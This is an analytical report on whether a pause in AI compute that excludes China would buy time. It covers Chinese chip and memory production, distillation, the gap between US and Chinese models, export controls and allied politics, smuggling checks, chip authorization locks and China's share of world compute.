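Reinforcement learning now makes up much more of training than it used to. The forum post on scaling laws estimates that the late-2025 American models may have used as much compute for it as for pretraining. Most of that work is generating attempts at a task, which many separate copies of the model can do at once. This does not require one large, tightly connected cluster, so a country whose chips are scattered among many data centers is at less of a disadvantage than it is in pretraining.

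Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's at generating text than in large training runs. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascends in large training runs, but only about three Ascend 950DTs when generating text. The smaller gap in text generation depends on fast memory, which half of Huawei's 2026 chips lack.

AI systems are also doing more of the research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling about every month. If agents can design and run experiments, a laboratory can use its compute for running models to improve its algorithms. A pause would take most of this ability away from American companies but not from Chinese ones. But Chinese agents would start out weaker, and they would compete for chips with users, experiments and training. The effect could be large,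 and it is the least predictable part of any forecast beyond 2027.

### Distillation and the gap between American and Chinese models

Chinese laboratories have also made up for limited compute by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers to make 10,750 examples in two languages, then used these to further train an Alibaba model. OpenAI's model is expensive to run, but it had to solve each problem only once because the answers could be reused indefinitely.

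Companies do this on a much larger scale. Anthropic said that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, according to Denain and Wu. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers have also borrowed from Chinese ones, by building products on their open models.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. US officials have an interest in emphasizing distillation because it supports their complaints of theft, and people close to the developers have an interest in playing it down.

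Tests of Kimi K3 provide some evidence for heavy reliance on distillation. British and American government institutes found that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in attacking software and could not complete the hardest exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. A model trained on another model's answers may learn to reproduce familiar solutions without learning to find new ones. But the result is weak evidence by itself, because CAISI, the American institute, based Kimi K3's cyber score on one benchmark with 41 tasks, and a shortage of compute for reinforcement learning could produce the same weakness.

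Most measurements put the gap between the two countries' models at six to eight months:

- By Epoch AI's index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and the gap varied between four and 14 months.
- CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April.
- In cyber skills, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in October, according to Epoch AI. It was the best of the models with freely downloadable weights.

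China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap between the two countries at about 3%, the lowest on record, but a few percent of a benchmark score can take months to gain. In December 2025, the best American model led DeepSeek-V3.2 by only about 6% on Epoch AI's index. Rankings also change quickly. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by September.

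These lags are much shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. Grok 4 used 20 times as much compute as Kimi K3, which is equivalent to almost three years of algorithmic progress at a rate of threefold a year. Better engineering may explain part of the discrepancy, and many American models used less compute than Grok 4. Distillation probably explains part of it too, because it transfers some of the benefit of American compute to Chinese models.

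A pause that idled the chips running American models would cut off that source, because Chinese laboratories could no longer send the models new questions. They would keep the answers they had already collected and any models they could download. Distillation could help them approach the frozen frontier, but they would have no stronger model to learn from beyond it. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by more advanced companies.

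### Matching and passing the frozen frontier

A Chinese laboratory would match the frozen frontier once the compute in its largest training run, adjusted for better algorithms, equalled the compute used to train the best foreign model. In the table below, the earlier dates assume a frontier of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, algorithms that improve threefold a year, and HBM on schedule. The later dates assume a frontier of 5 × 10²⁷ operations, algorithmic progress half as fast, and HBM a year late. Every case assumes a 100-day run, and every row but the last assumes that the government pools a quarter of the chips.

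| Case | China matches the frontier of January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Chinese parts only | Early 2028 to late 2029 |
| Plus existing stock | Second half of 2027 to early 2029 |
| Plus smuggling | At most about two months sooner |
| No pooling, one site the size of Horinger | Early 2028 to early 2031 |

China already has enough chips for the earliest date in the second case. It would still need months to assemble the pool, and its models are now six to eight months behind, so it could plausibly catch up in about the second half of 2027 at the earliest. The last row assumes the largest site keeps growing at the rate Epoch AI projects for Horinger. In that case, China could remain behind the frozen frontier throughout a two-year pause.

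Once China had caught up, it would probably advance the frontier slowly. Including its existing chip stock, improvements in chips and algorithms would together increase the effective compute of its largest training run two- to fivefold each year. Before the pause, American companies had been increasing training compute fivefold a year while algorithms improved about threefold, for a combined factor of 15. A year of Chinese progress would then equal roughly four to seven months at the old American pace, unless AI researchers sped it up.

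All these dates could be too early if American companies have unreleased models well ahead of their released ones, since the measured gaps compare only public models. They could be too late if Chinese laboratories use limited compute better than anyone else, which their short lag suggests is possible. A pause that began after 2027 would freeze the frontier at a higher level, but China would also have more chips of its own by then.

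## Whether other countries could reduce China's output

The forecasts of China's output to 2030 assume that its factories keep receiving foreign machines, spare parts and chemicals. Governments that wanted a deeper pause could cut off these supplies. Refusing to sell new machines would limit how far the factories could expand, and withholding parts and repairs would gradually reduce their existing output. Neither measure would disable the chips already in China, which will make up most of its compute until late 2028 at the earliest.

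### What the factories import

A wafer passes through the same few kinds of machine many times. A deposition tool adds a thin film, and a lithography machine (or scanner) prints a pattern in a light-sensitive coating called photoresist. An etching tool then cuts the pattern into the film, and an inspection tool looks for defects. For HBM, bonding machines then join the dies. The times in the last column are rough estimates based on how quickly each import wears out or runs out.

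| Import | Main foreign suppliers | Controls in December 2026 | When a complete cutoff would begin to hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New immersion DUV scanners | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon (Japan) | Dutch licenses for better models; older models still on sale | About 2029, by limiting growth |
| Etching and deposition tools | Lam Research, Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | US ban on sales to advanced factories; narrower Japanese limits | 1–2 years, mainly by limiting growth |
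| Inspection tools | KLA (US), Hitachi High-Tech (Japan) | US ban on sales to advanced factories; narrower Japanese limits | 1–2 years, through lower yields |
| HBM bonding machines | Besi (Netherlands), ASMPT (Singapore), Hanmi (South Korea) | Vary by country | Within a year, by limiting HBM growth |
| Spare parts and servicing | ASML, Tokyo Electron and their suppliers | US ban for American firms only | A few months to two years |
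| Photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu (Japan) | Few | 3–12 months, as stocks run out or expire |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US), Siemens (Germany) | US ban on sales to Huawei; few limits for most other designers | Two years or more, with new chip designs |

Cutting off China's supply of photoresist may be the quickest way to reduce its chip output. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the kind that immersion scanners use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). This photoresist usually deteriorates within about a year, so China could not store enough for a two-year pause. No country has tried a complete cutoff. When Japan tightened controls on photoresist exports to South Korea in 2019, it kept granting licenses, and South Korean factories kept running.

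Restricting design software would probably be the slowest way to reduce China's output. Huawei lost normal access to American design tools after the United States blacklisted it in 2019, yet it has designed several generations of Ascend chips since then.

### Refusing new machines

A ban on new scanners would have little effect on China's AI chip output for the next two years. The 2.2 million H100 equivalents projected for 2028 would need about 18,000 advanced wafer starts a month, which is probably within SMIC's present capacity. The ban would matter more around 2030, when the output in the most optimistic forecast would need several times as many wafer starts.

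Memory is more vulnerable, because CXMT needs additional tools before its DRAM lines can make HBM. If a ban on these tools held CXMT at 30,000 HBM wafer starts a month, the level forecast for the end of 2026, it could make enough HBM for about 550,000 H100e a year at its current yields. China's total output in 2028 would then be about 1.3 million H100e instead of 2.2 million, and more than half of it would come from chips with slower memory.

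A ban could not stop CXMT from getting better at using the machines it has. If its overall yield rose from 25% to 50%, the same 30,000 wafers a month would support 1.1 million H100e a year, making up most of the loss.

### Withholding parts and servicing

American toolmakers are not allowed to service China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still are, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. Both companies keep staff at the factories full time to calibrate machines and replace parts. @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer who claims 30 years' experience in lithography, estimates in *Lithography War* (2026) that China has about 350 immersion scanners in operation.

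Some experts think that all the machines would stop working within a year if foreign servicing ended. ChinaTalk doubts it. Most of the engineers who maintain the machines are Chinese and live in China, so factories could hire them directly. Parts would be harder to get. A scanner's laser wears out, for example, and the replacement usually comes from Cymer, which ASML owns, or Gigaphoton of Japan. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply a substitute, and unauthorized suppliers already sell copies of many other parts.

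China could also take parts from one scanner to repair another, and it has many more scanners than its AI chips need. A scanner that exposed 200 wafers an hour and ran 80% of the time would make about 115,000 exposures a month. If an advanced processor wafer needed 40 immersion exposures, one scanner could handle about 2,900 wafers a month, and SMIC would need 7 to 21 scanners for its 20,000 to 60,000 advanced wafer starts a month. If the scanners ran at half that speed, SMIC would need at most 42.

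Even if half of the working scanners failed each year, about 88 of the 350 would still work after two years. China could keep its advanced processor lines running by giving up many of its less advanced chips, if enough of the surviving scanners were precise enough and factories could move them. Memory makers would also need some of these scanners. Moving scanners would not help if China could not get lasers or photoresist. Every scanner uses these up, so the whole fleet would stop at about the same time.

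Earlier cutoffs had mixed results. In October 2018, the United States blacklisted Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese memory maker, and American engineers left its factory within days. It stopped production within months, before it had made memory in volume. The company survived, and Epoch AI expects it to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030. When American engineers left SMIC and other advanced Chinese factories in October 2022, the factories kept running and later expanded. They had experienced staff and could still get help from ASML and Tokyo Electron. A joint cutoff would be much harder to withstand, but Fujian Jinhua's case is weak evidence of how an established factory would fare.

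If a cutoff and a pause both began in January 2027, and the cutoff worked as well as its supporters hope, every advanced line would stop by the end of that year. Chips already in production would take about another five months to finish, so China would lose seven months of its 2028 output, or 0.7 to 1.3 million H100e. Its total compute at the end of 2028 would be 4.4 to 5.1 million H100e instead of 5.1 to 6.4 million, a reduction of only 14–20% after two years. By the end of 2029 the reduction would be 40–50%, so a cutoff would have a much larger effect in a long pause, or if it began well before a short one.

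### Chinese-made machines

China can already make many of the other tools it needs. ChinaTalk judges China's etching and deposition tools to be at or near the level that advanced chips require, though they may process fewer wafers than foreign tools, and China could not quickly build enough to replace all the foreign ones. Naura and AMEC are the main suppliers. SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed toolmaker, displayed a wide range of machines at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025, but that does not show that factories use them in volume.

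Lithography is much further behind. In July 2026, Reuters reported that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in August 2023, was making China's first immersion scanners to go into production (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, carried by The Straits Times, 2026). According to the report, Aishengna had absorbed teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest scanner maker, and Yuliangsheng, a SiCarrier affiliate that began testing a prototype in 2025. Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

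By July 30, Aishengna had delivered the first five scanners, and tests on 28 nm production had begun, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). JP Morgan Chase analysts cautioned that making a few scanners is different from making ones that stay accurate, fast and reliable over thousands of production runs.

If Aishengna's machines were as good as ASML's, 25 of them could handle about 72,000 advanced wafers a month by the calculation above, more than the highest estimate of SMIC's capacity. The machines' quality is therefore a bigger obstacle than their number. Multiple patterning demands much more precise alignment than printing a 28 nm layer once. Aishengna's machines could still help indirectly by taking over 28 nm work and freeing ASML scanners for advanced chips.

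Forecasts of when China will have its own advanced scanners differ by several years. Epoch AI expects them after 2030. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in June that China would not have immersion scanners on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. The July news concerned five machines under test, which is not commercial scale, though ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented it as an embarrassment for that forecast. James expects the first viable Chinese scanner capable of 7 nm production in 2038. @lithos_graphein also expects a long wait, because even Nikon cannot get its scanners into advanced factories, though @lithos_graphein considers them as good as ASML's.

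SMEE says that over 90% of the key components in its chipmaking scanners are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). That would protect production of those machines from a cutoff of foreign parts, but a high share of local parts is not evidence of how precise the machines are.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that China also had a prototype EUV machine. It could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip and was still years from production, so it should not affect China's output during any pause that begins before 2030.

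### Controls on memory, foundries and smuggling

The controls on foreign HBM probably affect China's output more than any other controls do, but they would have had a larger effect if they had started immediately. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in the last month before they began. After normal packaging losses, that was enough for 700,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 560,000 H100e, more than Huawei made in all of 2025. China has nearly used up that stockpile, so the full effect of the controls should appear in 2027.

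Another control is meant to prevent a repeat of the Sophgo case, in which TSMC unknowingly made 2.9 million dies for Huawei. Since January 2025, US rules have treated any advanced processor a foundry makes for an outside customer as a restricted AI chip, unless the designer is on an approved list or a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has too few transistors to be restricted. A repeat of the Sophgo case would help Huawei less today, because Huawei has more trouble getting memory than dies. If memory became plentiful, however, the same number of dies would be enough for more than 900,000 H100e.

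Smuggled chips are harder to control because they pass through many resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares ten ways to check exports that governments or companies could introduce within about a year. One of the most promising measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. The check works only once the chip is installed and connected, so it reveals little about chips in transit or in warehouses.

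Smugglers can deceive inspectors who visit data centers. US prosecutors say that people linked to Supermicro set up non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers in place of servers they had sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that equipment runs, and suggest asking owners at short notice to return randomly chosen chips.

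The US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, lacks the money and modern technology to do much of this work. The government has requested $450 million for it in the 2027 fiscal year, about 0.4% of Nvidia's data center revenue in a single quarter. The study therefore favors methods that exporters or private auditors can carry out.

Ending all smuggling of chips and memory in January 2027 would reduce China's compute at the end of 2028 by 7–9%, since most of the smuggled chips it will have by then are already in the country. Location checks can reveal that a chip has moved, but they can't switch it off. If new chips carried an authorization lock, any that were smuggled would stop working during a pause along with the rest.

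### Legislation and the need for allies

Congress may soon tighten several of these controls. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed on December 3, 2026 to add three bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes them:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
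- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines.

The MATCH Act would do the most to limit China's own production. It would ban exports of DUV scanners to all of China and write restrictions on five Chinese chip companies into law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they did not, the United States would claim authority over their machines because these contain or depend on American technology. The original bill would have banned servicing at restricted factories, but negotiators softened it to let ASML and others continue with US permission.

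Requiring ASML to have US permission to work in China may suit an emergency pause better than banning that work now. ASML could keep working there until a crisis, and the United States could then withdraw permission suddenly. A ban with 150 days' notice would give factories time to stockpile parts, as Chinese companies did with HBM when they had only a month. It would also mean that the United States could no longer threaten a cutoff by the time a pause began.

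@lithos_graphein gives another reason to keep ASML in China. If ASML left, Chinese engineers would be free to take apart $25 billion worth of scanners and collect operating data that even the factories cannot see today. @lithos_graphein believes this would let China build its own scanners. But copying such complex machines would probably take longer than a two-year pause, so the danger would come mainly after the pause ended.

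The Dutch government opposes the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in December, according to Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026). People's Daily Online, a Chinese state media outlet, reports in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) that the Dutch foreign minister and the EU's trade commissioner have also objected. The Netherlands wants to make its own export decisions, and it has a lot of money at stake. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the threatened sales at up to $9 billion.

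The United States can restrict some supplies largely by itself, including Nvidia chips, American design software, and tools from Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA. It has also applied its rules to HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, which must comply to keep using American technology. Restricting scanners and their servicing depends on the Netherlands, while restricting photoresist and many etching and deposition tools depends on Japan. Photoresist may be the hardest for Washington to restrict alone because it probably relies less on American technology. South Korea's agreement would matter for bonding machines, and the country has memory factories in China to protect. Finding smuggled chips would require help from Malaysia, Singapore and other countries along the route.

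Forcing allies to comply could fail. In 1982, the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the order a few months later. According to ChinaTalk, the MATCH Act is less likely to cause a similar break with allies, because Washington has negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan for years and the bill threatens particular companies more than it threatens national security. An emergency serious enough to justify a pause might also persuade allies to comply even if they reject the bill today.

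### Whether controls slow China or speed it up

Supporters of export controls argue that the controls keep China's output low for years. Critics reply that controls force China to become self-sufficient sooner, and some would sell China more chips to weaken Huawei. ASML argues that restricting sales of its machines would speed up China's self-sufficiency, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), but it would also lose revenue under tighter rules.

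The production data so far support part of each argument. Huawei's output rose by about two-thirds in 2026 despite the HBM controls, because it used foreign memory and made a chip that needs no HBM. The controls have not yet reduced total output, though they have probably slowed its growth. The clearest test will come in 2027, when Chinese designers would make less than the 1.1 million H100e they made in 2026 if they used only Chinese parts. If their output grows well beyond 1.1 million, either smuggling or Chinese memory production must be much higher than expected.

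Good evidence also suggests that controls encourage Chinese companies to replace foreign suppliers. After the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, Huawei had no new advanced phone processor for three years, until SMIC made one for a phone released in August 2023. Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment also rose sharply after 2022. But China wanted its own equipment long before these controls, and @lithos_graphein traces the country's failed attempts to make advanced scanners back nearly two decades.

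Controls can reduce China's output for several years while also speeding its progress toward self-sufficiency. Which effect matters more depends on when a pause happens. If a pause begins in 2027, the lost output matters more, because China is unlikely to have good scanners of its own before the pause ends. If a pause happens in the mid-2030s, earlier controls might have left China with an industry that no foreign government could interrupt.

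The case for selling chips to China to slow Huawei looks weaker. Huawei's output nearly tripled from 2024 to 2025, even though Nvidia was selling H20s there for much of that time. Shortages of memory and factory capacity limited Huawei's sales, so competition from Nvidia would have had little effect on how many chips Huawei made.

The chips sold would also add to China's compute immediately. If Nvidia had sold China 480,000 H200s in 2026, as Grunewald once forecast, Huawei's output would have had to fall by more than half, or 480,000 H100e, to leave China's total unchanged. The chips are much better than those the earlier rules allowed. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that looser rules could shrink the performance gap between restricted and unrestricted chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

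Selling Nvidia chips to China might slow Huawei more through software, because laboratories with enough Nvidia chips would do less to improve CANN, Huawei's programming platform for its AI chips. The effect could matter over many years, but nobody has measured it. The Chinese government has also limited purchases of Nvidia chips, partly to protect its own industry.

Selling only chips with an authorization lock would avoid some of the problem, because the chips would stop working during a pause. China would probably refuse them. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had such features.

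### Chinese retaliation

China can retaliate by withholding materials that other countries need. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers use in strong magnets for cars, weapons and precision machines. It also produces nearly all of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips. In December 2024, one day after the United States announced its HBM controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

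China's restrictions on rare earth exports have won concessions from the United States. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, China began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths, and some car factories stopped production within weeks. In May, the United States restricted sales of chip design software to China, but it lifted the restrictions about five weeks later under a deal that eased rare earth exports. In October, China announced much wider rules, which would have covered foreign products containing small amounts of its rare earths. It suspended them in November as part of a truce in which the United States suspended a rule extending its blacklist to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

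In late 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, and China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory in Guangdong. Carmakers began to run short of simple chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

China has already denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). ChinaTalk suggests that Beijing might respond less harshly to a law than to a presidential order, because Trump could say that Congress had left him no choice, but it says China might still restrict rare earths.

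A pause would make some of this retaliation less harmful, because participating countries would need fewer materials for new AI chips and data centers, but their car and weapons factories would still need as many rare-earth magnets as before. Building mines and refineries elsewhere takes years, so governments that planned to cut off China's chip factories would need to stockpile rare earths first.

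## How far a pause could cut world compute with China outside

Cutting off China's chip factories would do little to shrink its stock of AI chips within two years. A pause without China would therefore leave China's existing chips in use, and China's share of the world's compute limits how much the pause could cut the total.

### The limit

If China holds a share *s* of the world's compute and every other country cuts its own by a fraction *c*, the world total falls by

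world cut = (1 − *s*) × *c*

Since *c* cannot exceed 1, a pause that excludes China cannot cut world compute by 90% if China holds more than 10% of it, or by 99% if China holds more than 1%.

| Cut outside China | World cut if China holds 5% | World cut if China holds 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.5% | 79.2% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 83.6% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 87.1% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 88.0% |

If China has 5% of the world's compute, the other countries would have to switch off 94.7% of theirs to cut the world total by 90%. If China has 12%, the other countries could cut the total by at most 88%, even if they switched off everything.

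The same arithmetic gives China's share of the compute that remains. After a world cut of *T*, 1 − *T* of the original total is still running, including China's share of that total, *s*. China has more than half of the running compute whenever *T* is greater than 1 − 2*s*. If *s* is between 5% and 10%, any cut of 90% or more leaves China with most of the running compute.

### China's share at the end of 2026

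The totals for China and the world have to come from the same date because world compute is growing fast. Dividing China's 3.5 million H100e at the end of 2026 by the world's 20 million at the end of 2025 would give 17.5%, more than twice the correct share.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100e were new that year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, 2026 would add about 33 million H100e and bring the total to 53 million. Nvidia accounts for 23 million of that increase. Google's AI chips, called TPUs, account for much of the rest, since Epoch AI counts 2 million H100e of them shipped by Broadcom in the third quarter alone.

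China's 3.5 million would then be 6.6% of the world total, or 5.8% to 8.3% across the range of 3.1 to 4.4 million. If every other country cut its compute by 90%, the world total would fall by 84%. It would fall by 92% if they cut 99%, and by 93% if they shut down completely. A pause that excludes China could therefore barely achieve Buterin's 90% cut in world compute and could not achieve his 99% cut.

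Customs data suggest a higher Chinese share. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that China had about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute, because its chips are slower. The United States had 72% of the compute acquired since 2022 and took 78% of the new compute in the first half of 2026. If China still has 10% of the compute at the end of the year, it will own about 5.3 million H100e, and cutting world compute by 90% would require stopping every AI chip outside China.

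China's share of world compute also depends on what is measured. Its share of memory bandwidth is probably higher than its share of arithmetic, because Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by less in bandwidth than in arithmetic. But according to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. If new chips explain most of that difference, China's share of agent capacity is probably falling faster than its share of arithmetic, because it gets few of the newest chips. By any plausible measure, China still has more than the 1% of world compute that would remain after a 99% cut.

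### Which chips would stop

Buterin's lock works only on chips that leave the factory with his authorization module, and no AI chip has one today.

| Chips | H100e at the end of 2026 | Would the lock stop them? | What else could? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips with the module | None | Yes, within about a week | – |
| Older chips outside China | About 49 million | No | Government orders and inspections |
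| Chips abroad that Chinese companies rent (included in the row above) | About 1 million at the end of 2025 | Only if they have the module | Orders from the host country |
| Foreign chips that China bought legally | 560,000 | No | Chinese government |
| Chips smuggled into China | 900,000 | No, but it would stop future ones that had the module | Chinese government |
| Chips designed in China, mostly Ascends | 2 million | No | Chinese government |

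Rented chips count toward the country that hosts them, since its government can order them shut down. Epoch AI similarly attributes rented compute to the cloud company that owns the chips. But if Malaysia and the other host countries stayed out of the pause, the roughly one million H100e that Chinese companies rent would keep running. That is about 2% of the world's compute, enough to rule out a 99% cut even if China joined. In the formula, *s* therefore stands for the combined share of all countries outside the pause.

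A pause in early 2027 would have to rely on government orders to switch off data centers. Most orders would go to a few companies, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Large sites are also hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says intelligence services could probably find data centers as small as 10,000 H100e. However, orders can include exemptions, unlike the lock.

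### When the module would have to arrive

The later manufacturers start installing the module, the more unlocked chips there will be. The next table shows the largest cut the lock could achieve without any orders. It assumes that the amount of compute added worldwide doubles each year after 2026, which is slightly slower than the recent trend but close to Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia. The world's stock would then reach about 120 million H100e at the end of 2027 and 250 million a year later. The table also assumes that all new chips outside China have the module and that no old chips retire.

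| Module in all new chips from | Pause in January 2029 | Pause in January 2030 | Pause in January 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 52% | 76% | 88% |
| January 2029 | 0% | 51% | 75% |
| January 2030 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

For the first few years, old chips in participating countries would do much more than China's chips to limit how far a lock could cut world compute. If the module arrived in January 2028 and a pause began a year later, about 115 million H100e of unlocked chips outside China would still work, compared with roughly 6 million in China.

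The lock depends on rapid growth to make older chips a small share of the world's compute. If the world instead kept adding compute at the 2026 rate, a module installed in new chips from January 2028 would control only about half of the total by 2031.

Even January 2028 may be too early. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop a mechanism that could withstand a government secretly trying to defeat it, though less secure versions might take only months. They are optimistic that companies could add security mechanisms to existing chips in one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were. That would help with old chips in participating countries but not with those in China.

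### One, two and five years into a pause

Suppose a pause began in January 2027 and the other countries made their entire cut immediately by ordering data centers to close. Their remaining compute would stay constant while China's grew. The table leaves out further smuggling. Its five-year figures are very rough because they extend the projections of Chinese production by a year.

| Time since the start | China's compute (million H100e) | World cut, 90% elsewhere | China's share of running compute | World cut, 99% elsewhere | China's share of running compute |
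|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.5 | 84% | 41% | 92% | 88% |
| One year | 4.0–4.3 | 83% | 45–46% | 91–92% | 89–90% |
| Two years | 5.1–6.4 | 79–81% | 51–56% | 87–89% | 91–93% |
| Five years | 16–26 | 43–60% | 77–84% | 51–68% | 97–98% |

The cut in world compute would hardly change in the first year and would shrink by only three to five percentage points within two years. A five-year pause would lose much of its effect, because Chinese factories would by then have replaced a large part of the compute that the other countries switched off.

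China would hold most of the world's running compute from the first day if the participants cut theirs by more than about 93%. If they cut by 90%, China's share would pass half between spring and the end of 2028. A deeper cut by the participants lowers the world total but raises China's share of it.

These percentages compare running compute with the 53 million H100e at the start of the pause. Without a pause, the world might have 250 million by the end of 2028. A 90% cut outside China would leave the world with about 96% less than that after two years. Buterin did not specify which comparison he meant. The starting level matters more for stopping an AI system that already exists, since it would need compute now, while the no-pause level seems the better comparison for delaying systems that nobody has built yet.

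A later pause could cut a larger share of the world's compute. If growth continued until January 2029, China's share would fall to 2–3%, raising the largest possible cut in world compute to 97–98%. A 90% cut outside China would leave the participants with about 24 million H100e, roughly four times China's stock, and China would not overtake them until late 2031 at the earliest. But at the recent pace of American progress, two more years would multiply the effective compute behind the best models more than 200-fold. If the dangerous systems arrived during those two years, the pause would come too late.

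### The case that it buys time

The main reason for a pause without China is that China would advance the frontier of AI much more slowly than the United States has. In the fastest plausible case, a Chinese laboratory using a national pool of chips would match the frozen frontier in the second half of 2027, then advance it at roughly a third to three-fifths of the old American pace. By January 2029, China would have advanced the frontier by roughly five to nine months' worth of progress, compared with 24 months without a pause, so the pause would have delayed the most capable AI by 15 to 19 months. If the Chinese government did not pool the country's chips, the delay could be the full two years.

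This result is better than some advocates of a pause expect. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months, the time the nearest Chinese company would need to catch up. Their estimate leaves out the slower progress that would follow once China caught up. They also made it before the American lead in compute grew as large as it is now.

The participants would also keep their hardware. When the pause ended, they could switch about 50 million H100e back on, compared with the 5 to 6 million China would have after two years. Switching locked chips back on would take days.

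### The case that it hands China the lead

A hardware lead would help little if a rival could build something decisive during the pause. The danger is greatest if AI systems can do AI research, because the number of researchers would depend on how much compute a country can run. A 99% cut would leave the participants with about 500,000 H100e. China would have seven times as many, and it could use all of them to improve its models while the best American models stood idle. Scher and colleagues warn that automated research could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. If China reached that point first, the participants could be too far behind to catch up even after restarting their data centers.

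Chinese researchers would have strong models from the beginning of a pause. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. Switching off chips in the United States would not delete copies in China. China could use these models as research assistants, and for military work or cyberattacks while defenders elsewhere had far less AI.

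Fear of falling behind could also end the pause early. Companies and generals would press their governments to restart at the first report of a Chinese breakthrough, true or not. China would gain most from a pause it did not join, so it would have little reason to join later.

The size of this danger depends on how much research China's compute could support. After serving users, all Chinese companies together would have around 1.3 million H100e left for training and experiments, less than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If automated research could reach superhuman AI on so little compute, OpenAI would probably have been close to doing it already. But better algorithms could make the same chips sufficient within a year or two, and the government could divert chips from ordinary users to research. A pause of about a year therefore seems likely to gain time without giving China a decisive lead.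 A two-year pause would be much riskier, and the case for leaving China out of a five-year pause looks weak.

### If automated research arrives in 2027 or 2028

In late 2025, Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median forecasts for automated AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. Forecasts have since moved earlier, some to 2027 or 2028.

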